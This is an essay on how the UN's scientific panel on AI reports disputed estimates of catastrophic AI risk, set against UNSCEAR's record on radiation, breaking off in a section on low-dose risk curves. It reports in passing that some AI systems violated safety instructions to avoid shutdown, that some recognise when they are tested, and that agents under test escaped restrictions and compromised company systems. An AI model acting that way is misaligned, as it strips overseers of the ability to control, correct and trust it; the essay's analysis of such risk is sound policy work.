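# How an international scientific panel should report contested estimates of extreme AI risk

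## What the UN AI panel has said about extreme risk

An assessment panel is a group of experts whom governments or an international organisation appoint to review existing research. Its members judge how far to trust published work, without running experiments of their own, and report what researchers know, what they dispute and what nobody knows yet in a form that a minister or diplomat can use. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-known example, and the United Nations University (2025) lists nuclear energy, conservation and biodiversity among the other subjects that similar bodies have covered.

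In 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel). Governments want to hear from it on many topics, including extreme AI risk, meaning the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe such as mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Experts' estimates of that chance differ by a factor of a thousand or more. The panel still has to report on it, and its reports go to every government in the world.

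### Four terms

If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, and it rains on about thirty of them, the forecaster is doing well. Nobody can check a 5% probability of human extinction from AI this way, because extinction can happen only once. The 5% expresses how strongly someone believes it will happen, given the evidence that person has.

The tail of a probability distribution contains unlikely but severe outcomes. For example, a river town might have floods that do less than $1 million of damage in 99 years out of 100, and $500 million in the remaining one. The bad year adds $5 million to the average annual loss (1% of $500 million), while all the ordinary years together add less than $1 million. A town council that considered only a typical year would therefore overlook most of the average loss.

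Whether experts have a consensus depends on the statement they are asked to agree on. Suppose ten engineers inspect a bridge. Nine of them put the chance of a collapse within ten years at 1 in 10,000. The tenth distrusts one of the cables and puts it at 1 in 10. All ten can sign the sentence "the bridge may collapse", even though the tenth engineer's estimate is 1,000 times as high as the others'.

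The tenth engineer's estimate is a minority judgment, meaning a considered estimate or conclusion that some members of a group hold and most reject. The sentence that the ten engineers signed includes neither this estimate nor the majority's estimate of 1 in 10,000.

### The panel and its mandate

According to the panel's *FAQ*, the General Assembly set it up by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325, and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from a list the Secretary-General recommended. The 19 women and 21 men come from universities, companies and civil society in all five UN regions, and no more than two share a nationality. In March they elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, is one of the best-known scientists to warn that humans could lose control of AI. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won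 the Nobel Peace Prize.

Members serve in a personal capacity, speaking for themselves rather than for a government or employer. People dispute whether this makes the panel independent enough of the industry, and Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the UN itself had acknowledged conflicts.

Under the panel's terms of reference, quoted in CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, members synthesise and analyse existing research and produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report" a year. They may describe a danger and the known ways of dealing with it, but the choice among those ways is up to governments, which meet in a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel describes its mandate as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements",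 so recording who disagrees about what is part of its job.

The resolution confines the panel to the non-military domain, so any estimate the panel made of the chance of catastrophe would leave out military AI and autonomous weapons. The resolution also contains no procedure for writing a report. Tony Oweke, who earlier negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and settled for a vague text. The climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of all member states that decides on such rules. The AI panel's resolution does not say how to set them, including any rule for what happens when the panel's members disagree.

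### The July report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a few days before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. The report mentions catastrophe in a handful of sentences. Most of the text covers other topics, such as benchmark scores, jobs, deepfakes, children, and the thousands of languages that AI systems handle badly.

The panel's main statement on extreme risk is in its executive summary, where it wrote that the gap between rapidly improving AI capabilities and effective ways of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It gave several examples. People with little expertise could use advanced AI for cyberattacks, fraud or the misuse of biotechnology. Reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous systems are lacking. There are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents, programs that plan and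 act on their own towards a goal, will follow their instructions, and in laboratory tests some systems have already violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

The panel used the word "may" instead of giving an estimate, so an expert who puts the chance at 1 in 10 and one who puts it at 1 in 10,000 could both agree with that sentence. Later, the panel wrote that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as agents get more freedom to act, and that the growing use of AI to write code for AI development makes loss of control more likely. These statements describe how the risk changes, but not how large it is. A risk could grow significantly by tripling from 1 in a million to 3 in a million, or from 10% to 30%.

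The panel ends the same section more strongly, writing that agentic AI "demands action" and that rules on liability and oversight need to change so that society does not build and deploy systems "with a potential for catastrophic harm". This reads much like a recommendation, and the panel does not say there how likely the harm is.

The panel treated economic forecasts quite differently, reporting that they "span an order of magnitude" and then describing the range. Conservative estimates are that AI will add less than 1% to total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) over ten years. Intermediate estimates are that it will raise gross domestic product by 5% to 7% over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The panel also gave the median from a large survey of economists, AI researchers and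 forecasters, and noted that respondents disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb a given advance in AI, and much less about whether the advance would come.

So the members know how to show a spread of expert opinion and say what drives it, but they did neither for the sentence on catastrophic outcomes. The report ends with a list of evidence gaps, areas in which the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". The list includes labour markets, the environment and the use of AI for biological attacks, but omits loss of control. The panel called the entries examples, so the omission may mean little, but a government official who consulted the list would not learn that science cannot yet settle questions about loss of control either.

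The panel described an "evidence dilemma" to governments instead of giving them a number. Policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time it exists, it may be too late to act. The panel gave several reasons why the evidence lags. Developers hold most of the data about their own systems. A test stops being informative once models score close to 100% on it. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, which makes the results hard to trust. The panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

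It describes the problem fairly, but it matters only where a mistake is permanent. If governments could repair the damage afterwards, they would lose little by waiting for better evidence. The panel did write that mistakes with AI "are not always reversible". How much that should influence a government depends on the probability of irreversible mistakes, which is the missing number.

### What "broad consensus" covers

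The report opens with a disclaimer that the content represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm agreement that is "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning unanimous. Few texts by 40 people could do without such a clause, but it leaves readers unable to tell which points some members rejected, how many members did so, or whether the sentence on catastrophe was among those points.

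Ressa described the drafting at a press briefing on the day the report was published. The quotations here come from the United Nations' automatic transcript. The members wrote the report in about a month and a half. Ressa said that when forty scientists have to agree, they do not end up with the most frightening version but "build toward the center". The more members disputed a finding, the more evidence and negotiation were needed to include it. Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and "the minimum we all agree on".

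This is hard to reconcile with the disclaimer, because if all 40 members agreed on everything in the text, none of them needed permission to withhold an endorsement. If Ressa is right that the report is a floor, some members are more worried than it indicates, and their views are minority judgments that nobody wrote down. Other members may be less worried, though Ressa did not mention any, and a compromise text would omit their estimates too.

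Bengio spent much of the briefing on uncertainty. He said AI progress could stall next month, continue exponentially, or speed up further as AI takes over AI research. He said he was agnostic about which would happen, and argued that governments need decisions that hold up in all three cases. An AFP reporter brought up the climate panel and asked whether the scientists should at least be able to warn that some path could lead to the end of humanity. The co-chairs answered by discussing the panel's mandate and the evidence dilemma, but neither addressed the possibility of human extinction.

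Bengio argued for the narrow mandate on the grounds that facts and preferences are different kinds of thing and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". This is a sound reason for staying out of policy, and the fights over the climate panel's summary, which Bengio mentioned, support it. But it doesn't explain why there are no estimates, because by his distinction the likelihood of a catastrophe and the extent of expert disagreement about it are matters of fact.

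The panel's wording is loose, so journalists have to interpret it. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that, according to the panel, there are no guarantees the technology will not cause catastrophic harm. In the report, the lack of a guarantee applies only to whether AI agents obey instructions, and the catastrophic outcomes come in a different sentence. The Reuters version is a reasonable reading, but it is noticeably more frightening than the report's wording.

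### The September brief

On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, a shorter paper on a single issue. The brief responded to an incident that summer in which AI agents under test at OpenAI got around their restrictions and compromised systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people have no reliable way to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own.

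The panel was more explicit about likelihood than it had been in July. It does not estimate the probability or timing of severe loss of control, according to the page that introduces the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The press release adds that the panel does not predict severe loss of control, but does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. The panel was right to say so, because people often infer "this will not happen" from "nobody can show that this will happen".

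In its passage most directly about extreme risk, the panel wrote that some experts consider outcomes such as human marginalisation or extinction plausible, while "others dismiss these scenarios as highly unlikely". It then stated, "No reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available." *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) quotes this passage in order to attack it.

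This is progress compared with July, because the panel used the word "extinction" and acknowledged two camps. But the camps as described need not disagree, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could call it both plausible and highly unlikely. "Some" and "others" could also describe a field split evenly or nine to one. Even without reliable estimates, a panel can report the range of unreliable ones, the reasons people give for them, and why it trusts none of them. The members had come close to doing this for economic growth two months earlier.

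The press release and news coverage of the brief were less reserved in tone than its position on probability. In the press release, the panel wrote that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". A day later an AFP story, Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026), ran under a headline in which the panel warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric about AI. Someone who read only the headlines would have learned in July that the panel could not rule out catastrophe and in September that talk of catastrophe was overdone, and both messages are consistent with a text that gives no figure for the probability.

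### The criticism, and what answers there are

Within a week of the July report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel has a mandate to document disagreement but had published "a smoothed broad consensus" instead. They are researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, and Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. A group of 40 experts from many disciplines and regions can be expected to disagree, and showing that disagreement is much of the group's purpose. They asked the panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions, including what counts as consensus and what happens to minority positions, and to set out competing views with the basis for each.

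They misquote the disclaimer slightly, as "no member endorses every point". That would mean that all 40 members objected to something, whereas the actual sentence only allows for the possibility. Their larger criticism is also too broad, because the July report does show disagreement in places. It does so on economic forecasts and on jobs, where the panel set American data showing falling employment among young workers beside Danish data showing almost no effect. The criticism does hold for catastrophic risk, where the report gives only one sentence that every member could accept.

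Other groups have planned for expert disagreement. Under the rules for the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a separate international project that Bengio also leads, authors must acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and may note dissenting views where differences persist. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have let an advisory council add dissenting opinions to the annual report as footnotes. Neither method is unusual, and a footnote takes little effort to add.

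A further objection, from Tucker and colleagues, is that the report foregrounds catastrophic risk while treating the harms of existing AI systems more thinly, and that these priorities mirror the research agendas of some prominent members. The claim about coverage is unconvincing by page count, since deepfakes, chatbots that encourage self-harm, child safety and neglected languages fill whole sections and catastrophe gets a few lines. Their point about method is still valid. Ressa presented the text as a minimum that understates the members' real concern, while Tucker and colleagues suspect that a few members made the text more concerned than it would otherwise have been. Outsiders cannot settle which account is closer to the truth, because the panel has published no record of which members held which views.

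In October, Tucker and colleagues called "no reliable estimate" a "presumed neutral position" that in practice serves to justify concern about AI models. They see the incident as ordinary corporate misconduct, a failure of secure design and oversight, and argue that legal liability is reason enough to act without appealing to a contested story about extinction. An earlier Tech Policy Press essay, *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, goes further and describes warnings of existential risk as free advertising for the industry.

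The critics' argument is partly persuasive. A panel that devotes its first brief to loss of control has already told governments to worry about it, whatever it then writes about probability. But the claim that liability is enough is a view about policy, which the panel has no mandate to adopt. Adopting it would also leave the factual question unanswered, because an incident that is a company's fault can also be evidence about how more capable systems will behave. If the critics think extinction is very unlikely, their estimate, with reasons, would help a panel more than a request to drop the subject.

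Neither the panel nor its co-chairs appear to have answered these articles directly. Ressa's remarks about the floor came a week before the first of them. The July critics had asked whether governments filter the panel's texts, and the closest thing to a reply is a line in the September press release that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". There is still no public account of how the members handle disagreement among themselves. The panel has time to write one before its next annual report, which is due in May 2027 according to its *Preliminary Report* page.

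### Why radiation is a useful precedent

The UN has been in a similar position with radiation. The General Assembly set up the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) in 1955, and the committee has reported to governments on radiation's dangers ever since. The longest-running dispute in its field is over the linear no-threshold model (LNT), the assumption that extra cancer risk is proportional to radiation dose, however low the dose.

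Scientists disputed the harm from radiation, as they now dispute the harm from AI. Researchers could count extra cancers among people who had received high doses, but at low doses they could not distinguish any extra cases from the cancers people get anyway, so they had to extrapolate. The UN AI panel also extrapolates, from laboratory tests and incidents like the one at OpenAI to systems that do not exist yet. The governments that received the radiation findings had a stake in them. Some were testing nuclear weapons or building reactors, much as some now host the leading AI companies and others depend on those companies.

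The comparison makes AI risk look better understood than it is in one respect, because nobody has data from an AI catastrophe to extrapolate from. Radiation researchers had data on high doses from the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and disagreed about how to extrapolate to lower doses.

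## How UNSCEAR agrees on a report

The General Assembly chooses UNSCEAR's member countries, currently 31, and each sends a delegation of scientists. An objection to a sentence in a report therefore comes from a national delegation, and several of these countries own nuclear weapons or run reactors.

### From first draft to General Assembly

*Audit of United Nations Environment Programme secretariat functions* (2026), by the UN's internal auditors (OIOS), gives the fullest recent description of how the committee works, covering its staff, money and procedures. Members approve a programme of work every five years and revisit it at each annual session. The secretariat, an office of eight posts in Vienna, plans the evaluation of each topic and recruits experts and consultants, who review published studies and draft a long scientific annex on it. A bureau of five elected officers and three advisers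 follows the work between sessions.

Governments also supply much of the data. When the UN Information Service reported on one survey of public exposure to radiation, 104 states had named a contact person but only 53 had sent figures. The committee wanted more from Africa, Latin America and Asia.

The drafts then go to the annual session, which lasts about a week. Around 180 scientists from 30 member states attended the 2024 session (UN Information Service, 2024). Delegations comment, ask for changes and approve the text together. The committee sends a short report to the General Assembly and publishes the annexes separately. Diplomats debate the report and pass a resolution about the committee's work, but they do not edit the science. In a 2019 UN General Assembly debate, the chair described the mandate as purely scientific, with no advice on protection or policy.

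This process takes years. An annex on radiation and circulatory disease was due in 2023. The members approved it in 2025, and it had still not been published in March 2026, according to OIOS. By contrast, the UN AI panel wrote its first report in about six weeks.

### Why governments set it up

In the mid-1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were testing nuclear weapons in the open air, and winds carried the fallout across borders. The people of the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested, petitioned the UN in 1954 to stop the explosions. In 2010 their delegate recalled that the UN had responded with two resolutions that allowed further testing (United Nations, *Amid 'Renaissance of Nuclear Energy', Users Eager to Evaluate Risk*, 2010). In December 1955 the General Assembly created a 15-country committee to assess the effects of the radiation.

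The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology, gives a benign account of these origins. Its short official history, *UNSCEAR*, traces the committee to scientists who warned their governments about fallout.

But the proposal came from the United States, which was doing much of the testing. The American delegate reminded the Assembly of this in December 1958 and added that his country had supplied about 20% of the papers the committee received (UN General Assembly, *First Committee, 1011th Meeting*, 1958). The United States had also helped to set up 94 monitoring stations in 14 countries.

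By May 1958, the United States, the committee's sponsor, had grown nervous about its first report. In a secret State Department message that month, *Telegram 1310 From USUN*, Henry Cabot Lodge, the US ambassador to the UN, wrote that he expected the draft to strengthen opposition to nuclear tests. He said that few of the facts were new and that many came from a report by the US National Academy of Sciences. But the Academy's report had included qualifications about the security of the West that the UN draft lacked, and the UN's name would bring the findings worldwide attention.

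Lodge listed passages that he thought newspapers and rival governments would quote out of context. According to one, people who live on rice (in practice, Asians) might receive five times as large a radiation dose to their bone marrow as milk drinkers (Americans and Britons). He advised that if Washington was moving towards suspending tests, it should announce this before the report came out.

The telegram is good evidence of what one government feared in 1958, but weaker evidence of what it wanted in 1955 and no evidence about the other fourteen governments. Still, the State Department was following the committee's drafting closely enough to have a view on a single paragraph. It regarded a Belgian draft of the conclusion as the best it could get.

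### The 1958 report

The committee adopted its 228-page report in June and published it in August. India's delegate told the Assembly that no earlier international document had tried to quantify the radiation hazards from different sources. He considered the estimates, though rough, among the most important parts of the report.

The estimates were very rough. In the draft that Lodge read, continued testing could cause between 2,000 and 30,000 cases of leukaemia a year on the most pessimistic assumptions. The range for bone tumours was 6,000 to 170,000, and for major genetic defects 1,000 to 120,000. The members still published estimates, but warned that these could be too low or too high. N.Z. Press Association's *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health*, a newspaper report from that August, quotes their warnings that humanity should "proceed with great caution in view of a possible underestimation"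 and that the committee's present estimate possibly "exaggerates the hazards" of long exposure to low levels of radiation.

The members also described a problem close to what the UN AI panel now calls the evidence dilemma. In 1958 they warned, with figures, that a slow rise in radioactivity might do appreciable damage to large populations before anyone could identify radiation as the cause, because its effects take years to appear and look like illnesses with other causes.

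Members argued hardest over the conclusion. They agreed to write that all steps to reduce people's exposure "will act to the benefit of human health", and that these steps included ending contamination from nuclear explosions. They added that controlling the sources of radiation involved national and international decisions outside their remit. The Soviet Union wanted the report to call for an immediate end to nuclear tests. India wanted it to declare that tests were the main source of the current rise in worldwide contamination. The committee adopted neither text but printed both in footnotes with the votes.

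| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet text: end nuclear tests immediately | 3: Czechoslovakia, Soviet Union, United Arab Republic | 10: Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Mexico, Sweden, United States | 2: Belgium, India |
| Indian text: tests are the main source of rising contamination | 5: Brazil, France, India, Japan, United States | 5: Argentina, Australia, Britain, Mexico, Sweden | 5: Belgium, Canada, Czechoslovakia, Soviet Union, United Arab Republic |

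The country lists come from the N.Z. Press Association, and each adds up to the committee's 15 members. In the December debate, the Soviet delegate cited the footnote on page 41 of the report that contains his country's text.

Only the first vote appears to follow Cold War lines. In the second, the United States voted to name nuclear tests as the main source of the rise, while the Soviet Union, which was campaigning against tests, abstained. The newspaper gives no reasons, but perhaps the Soviet delegation thought the Indian text too mild to support.

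In the December debate, Sweden's delegate, the physicist Sievert, told the Assembly that members had been unanimous on the science and that their disagreement over the concluding paragraph was mainly about the committee's terms of reference. His account fits the Soviet text, because a scientist can believe that tests are harmful and still think that demanding an end to them is outside a scientific committee's role. It fits the Indian text less well, because whether tests were the main source of the rise is a factual question, and the members split evenly on whether to answer it.

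In 1958, the committee expressed uncertainty about the size of the hazard through wide ranges and the double warning. It used footnotes naming the countries to record their disagreement over what to conclude.

Lodge had predicted that people would read even the Belgian compromise as a call to suspend testing, and the New Zealand headline proved him right. In the December debate, governments picked the passages that suited them. The Soviet delegate said, without giving a range, that continued testing could cause 3,750,000 cases of leukaemia, bone cancer and serious genetic damage within a generation. South Africa's delegate pointed to the sentence about "wide margins of uncertainty". The American delegate noted that the dose figures closely matched those of the National Academy of Sciences.

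Yet all three supported a resolution to keep the committee going. The Soviet delegate used the footnote to argue that his country's wording had been more forthright than the majority's, then praised the committee as a scientific body that should remain one. Printing the record of its defeat seems to have made the report easier for the Soviet Union to accept. The IAEA credits the 1958 report and its 1962 successor with providing the scientific basis for the 1963 treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests. The IAEA is a sympathetic source, and the treaty had many other causes, but printing the votes clearly did not ruin the report.

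### Chernobyl

No similar footnotes seem to have followed those two. By 2010 the committee was telling the Assembly that its way of working "depended largely on consensual decision-making among scientists". Members who disagreed now had to get their point into the common text or see it left out. Some of the countries with the most at stake were not members.

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet Union had a seat on the committee, but Ukraine and neighbouring Belarus did not, though both had their own seats at the UN. The UN General Assembly's *Summary Record of the 3rd Meeting* (1990) records the Belarusian delegate as saying that Soviet secrecy and central control over all atomic matters had made it hard for the republic to give the committee information about the accident. The delegate also said that official estimates of the health of those affected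 had proved inaccurate. According to Belarus, the disaster had affected a third of its territory and a fifth of its people.

Two years later, Ukraine's delegate was blunter, reporting that more than 5 million people, including a million children, were suffering the after-effects of high radiation. The delegate also said that blood diseases had tripled since the early 1980s and that thyroid disease and immune impairment had more than quadrupled, according to the UN General Assembly's *Summary Record of the 3rd Meeting* (1992). The committee could not simply adopt these figures. Recorded illness can also rise because doctors look harder for it or because people are poor and frightened, and the Ukrainian figures did not separate these causes from radiation.

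International bodies eventually settled on a much smaller toll. UNSCEAR took part in the 2005 Chernobyl Forum with the IAEA, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the three affected states. The Forum called the accident a "low-dose event" and concluded that most people living in contaminated areas were highly unlikely to suffer harm from radiation. *UN approves radiation advice*, an article from the nuclear industry's news service, World Nuclear News, describes thyroid cancer from radioactive iodine as the accident's only major radiation-related effect on public health.

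The anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott complained that the WHO "didn't do any studies of Chernobyl, they just did estimates", as quoted in Global Issues' *U.N. Downplays Health Effects of Nuclear Radiation* (2013). That description would also fit UNSCEAR, which reviews other people's studies. Relying on others' data is a weakness if the people who hold it keep it secret, as they did in the first years after Chernobyl, but it does not show that the later conclusions were wrong.

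Norman Gentner, the committee's chair in 2010, told the Assembly that opinions differed widely on how many deaths to expect from Chernobyl. His "holy grail" was a biological signature that would distinguish a cancer caused by radiation from any other. Without one, nobody can count the deaths directly, and estimates of the total depend on what scientists assume about small doses. Scientists can therefore agree that few cases can be attributed to radiation while disagreeing widely about how many it caused.

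### Seats, money and the IAEA

Belarus suggested enlarging the committee in 1990. Twenty years later, Belarus and Ukraine were still observers, along with Finland, Pakistan, South Korea and Spain, and Ukraine's delegate complained that this status excluded the country from decisions about an accident on its own territory. Existing members replied that a large increase would make the committee less efficient. They objected partly because they preferred consensus, which is harder to reach in a larger group.

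Pakistan pointed out that the original 15 members had made up nearly a fifth of the UN's membership, a share that had since shrunk greatly. India refused to share its seat with a neighbour. Indonesia warned that deciding which countries should be members could look like an attempt to politicise the committee. The Assembly admitted all six observers in 2011, bringing the committee to 27 members.

By then, recorded votes about the committee were mostly about who sat on it. In 2018 the United States proposed an amendment to the annual resolution and lost by 17 votes to 7, with 114 abstentions. The Assembly then voted 136 to 2 to keep a clause on how it would admit future members, with Israel and the United States against, according to UN General Assembly's *Effects of atomic radiation* (2018). Anyone can look up how a country such as Mongolia voted on the amendment, but not what view any delegation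 took on the cancer risk from Chernobyl.

Governments have also disagreed about who should run the secretariat, which the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) has hosted since the 1970s. In 1992 they considered merging it with the IAEA's, and Canada and Czechoslovakia objected. The IAEA promotes nuclear technology, so it has an interest in how dangerous radiation looks, and Canada argued that the committee had to be independent in perception as well as in reality. The secretariats stayed separate, though UNSCEAR and the IAEA work closely together and signed their first formal memorandum in 2022.

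The committee is independent of the IAEA but not entirely of UNEP. In 2018 it asked the UN's auditors to investigate how UNEP was recruiting the committee's scientific secretary. A delay in filling the post was one reason that year's session had to be postponed. In 2025 the committee complained to the Assembly that UNEP seemed to be drawing it into UNEP's own programme of work, which the committee thought could undermine its autonomy.

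The secretariat has little money. Its regular budget for 2025 was about $1.2 million. Ten states gave a further $232,656 over two years to a trust fund, which held only $3,651 by March 2026. Four of the eight posts were vacant that month, partly because of a UN hiring freeze, and the committee had to postpone its 2026 session.

Australia's delegate explained in 2010 that the committee manages with so few resources because member states send more than 100 experts to its meetings and pay for them. This is probably the only affordable way to review so much research, but countries with large nuclear programmes have more experts to send.

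### Fukushima

After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011, more than 80 scientists spent two years assessing the radiation for UNSCEAR. Delegations from 27 countries went through their draft in Vienna in May 2013. On the last day of the meeting, the committee announced its findings in *No Immediate Health Risks from Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (UN Information Service, 2013). It said that doses to the public were low or very low, and that it was unlikely anyone would be able to attribute future illness to them. The chair, Carl-Magnus Larsson, said the report had "the full confidence of the Committee".

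However, Molitor (2013), in *Shocked UNSCEAR members in Belgium protest*, reported for the broadcaster RTBF that the Belgian delegation thought the draft minimised the accident and went back on lessons from Chernobyl. They had threatened not to sign it, and some had considered walking out. They complained that averages diluted the doses of the worst-affected people and that the Japanese government and the plant's operator had withheld details about workers. They also objected that the draft ruled out risks to the foetus in advance. The other side offered to include their objections, and those of mainly British experts, in a revised text.

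Molitor relied partly on unnamed sources and plainly sympathised with the Belgians. The English version of the account is by Alex Rosen, then vice-chair of the German branch of an anti-nuclear physicians' group. But Molitor names the head of the Belgian delegation, Hans Vanmarcke, who had presented his criticisms to Belgium's radiation protection association. The account also does not flatly contradict the official announcement, which mentioned that members had made recommendations for the final draft but did not indicate how serious these were.

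According to Molitor, British and Australian members backed the Belgians, while most of the pressure to play down the accident came from Russian, Belarusian, American, Polish and Argentine experts. If that is right, Belarus's position had changed greatly since 1990. Molitor also reports that a Belgian expert once complained in writing about a delegate's conflict of interest, and that the committee refused to mention the letter in its minutes. In 1958, by contrast, a Soviet diplomat could cite by document number what the Egyptian scientist Halawani had told the committee about the danger of French tests in the Sahara.

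Pressure also came from the opposite direction. In October 2013 Japan's delegate, on direct instructions from Tokyo, asked the committee "to give balance" to its evaluation of workers' internal exposure. Japan objected that the committee had mentioned only reasons why the estimates might be too low, when there were also reasons why they might be too high (United Nations, 2013). This is a fair scientific point, if true, and Japan offered to send evidence. But the request also came from the government responsible for the accident response, after newspapers had embarrassed it. The campaign group Human Rights Now and 63 Japanese organisations, by contrast, wanted the report revised towards more caution about low doses.

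Much of the quarrel was about the committee's statement that it did not expect a "discernible" increase in cancer among adults. About 35% of people get cancer anyway, so a million people will have around 350,000 cases. If radiation added another 300, no study could detect them, because chance alone can move the total by several hundred. The committee could then correctly report no discernible increase even though the accident had caused 300 cases of cancer.

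The choice of group also matters. A few months earlier, the WHO had estimated a 70% higher risk of thyroid cancer for girls exposed as infants in the most contaminated area. UN News' *Japan's 2011 nuclear disaster 'unlikely' to have future health affects* reported this estimate alongside UNSCEAR's conclusion. Thyroid cancer is rare, so a large relative increase in a small group can go undetected in national statistics. Both findings could be correct, but a parent in that area would want to know the WHO's estimate.

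Vanmarcke stayed on the committee and became its vice-chair in 2015 and its chair in 2017, according to Focus on Belgium. In *Future of Radiation Protection*, a set of conference slides, Vanmarcke (2018) criticised the "no discernable increase" message as unhelpful, because it reflects the limits of population studies and is not evidence that low doses are harmless. He was equally critical of the alarming alternative of multiplying a tiny individual risk by a huge population and announcing a theoretical number of victims.

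His rise suggests that the committee does not punish dissenters, which counts in its favour. But these were slides that a chair presented at a colloquium, and the governments that received the Fukushima findings in 2013 were unlikely to see them.

### What agreement bought

The IAEA and the WHO have stated that nobody could develop radiation safety standards without UNSCEAR's work. Ukraine, despite its complaints about Chernobyl, told the General Assembly in 2010 that international harmonisation on safety would have been impossible without the committee. Governments that agree on little else accept its figures, and these shared figures are valuable when they have to write compatible rules for X-rays, reactors and food.

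There is also a good reason to leave votes out of the report. UNSCEAR's delegates represent states, and if the committee published a count by country on every contested risk, ministries would have more reason to tell their scientists how to vote. The votes might then reflect countries' energy policies more than the evidence on radiation. This concern applies much less to the UN AI panel, whose members do not represent governments.

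It is less clear that UNSCEAR gained its authority by hiding disagreement. The committee won much of its reputation with the 1958 report, which gave ranges spanning a factor of 100 and recorded two failed proposals in its footnotes. This is only one early success, and a published split over the cancer figures themselves might have done more damage than one over a call to end nuclear tests. Still, that success is evidence against the idea that governments will only trust scientists who appear to agree.

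A health minister reading the report in 2013 would have seen that it had the committee's full confidence, but not that one delegation had threatened to withhold its signature or that others shared some of its concerns. The Belgian complaints about averaged doses and missing worker data were specific enough to check, and a page setting them out beside the majority's reply would have let the minister's advisers do so. The committee printed the votes in 1958, so we know that Belgium abstained on both proposals that year, but most of what we know about its position in 2013 comes from a journalist's sources.

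## The dispute over radiation risk at low doses

UNSCEAR's disputes over Chernobyl and Fukushima reflect a disagreement about the shape of the curve used to estimate the risk from low doses of radiation based on the risk from high ones. Scientific bodies have drawn different curves from much the same studies.

### Dose and excess risk

The absorbed dose is the energy that radiation deposits per kilogram of tissue, measured in grays (Gy). One gray is one joule per kilogram. Alpha particles do more damage than X-rays for the same energy, and some organs are more sensitive than others. Specialists therefore weight the absorbed dose by the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs exposed, and give the result in sieverts (Sv). For X-rays or gamma rays over the whole body, 1 Gy is 1 Sv.

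A sievert is a large dose, so most exposures are measured in thousandths (mSv) or millionths (µSv) of a sievert. An American receives about 3 mSv a year from natural sources. A chest X-ray adds about 0.1 mSv and a whole-body CT scan about 10 mSv. "Low dose" usually means a dose below about 100 mSv.

Excess risk is the probability of harm that a dose adds to a person's baseline risk. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers (cancers other than those of the blood). If a dose of 1 Sv raises the risk of such a death to 25%, the excess risk is 5 percentage points. Epidemiologists often report the excess relative risk instead, which is the increase divided by the baseline, here 5 divided by 20, or 25%. The same result can therefore be described as "5% more" or "25% more" risk.

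The 5% is realistic. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose recommendations most national regulators follow, uses roughly 5% per sievert for a general population.

### Five curves through one point

The five curves in the table all give an excess risk of 5% at 1 Sv. D is the dose in sieverts, and apart from the shared 5%, the constants are only for illustration.

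| Curve | Excess risk | At 1 Sv | At 100 mSv | At 10 mSv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.05D | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Linear-quadratic | 0.025D + 0.025D² | 5% | 0.275% | 0.025% |
| Purely quadratic | 0.05D² | 5% | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
| Threshold at 100 mSv | 0 up to 0.1 Sv, then 0.0556(D − 0.1) | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Hormetic | 0.0625D² − 0.0125D | 5% | −0.06% | −0.012% |

The linear curve, LNT, fits a simple biological mechanism in which a single track of radiation can start a cancer by damaging a cell's DNA, so twice as many tracks mean twice the chance of cancer. If a cancer needed two tracks to hit the same place, the chance would rise with the square of the dose, as on the quadratic curve. The linear-quadratic curve allows for both mechanisms.

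The threshold model holds that the body repairs or removes all the damage from doses below a certain level. The hormesis model holds that a little radiation stimulates these defences enough to prevent more cancers than it causes. On the hormetic curve in the table, radiation is beneficial up to 200 mSv.

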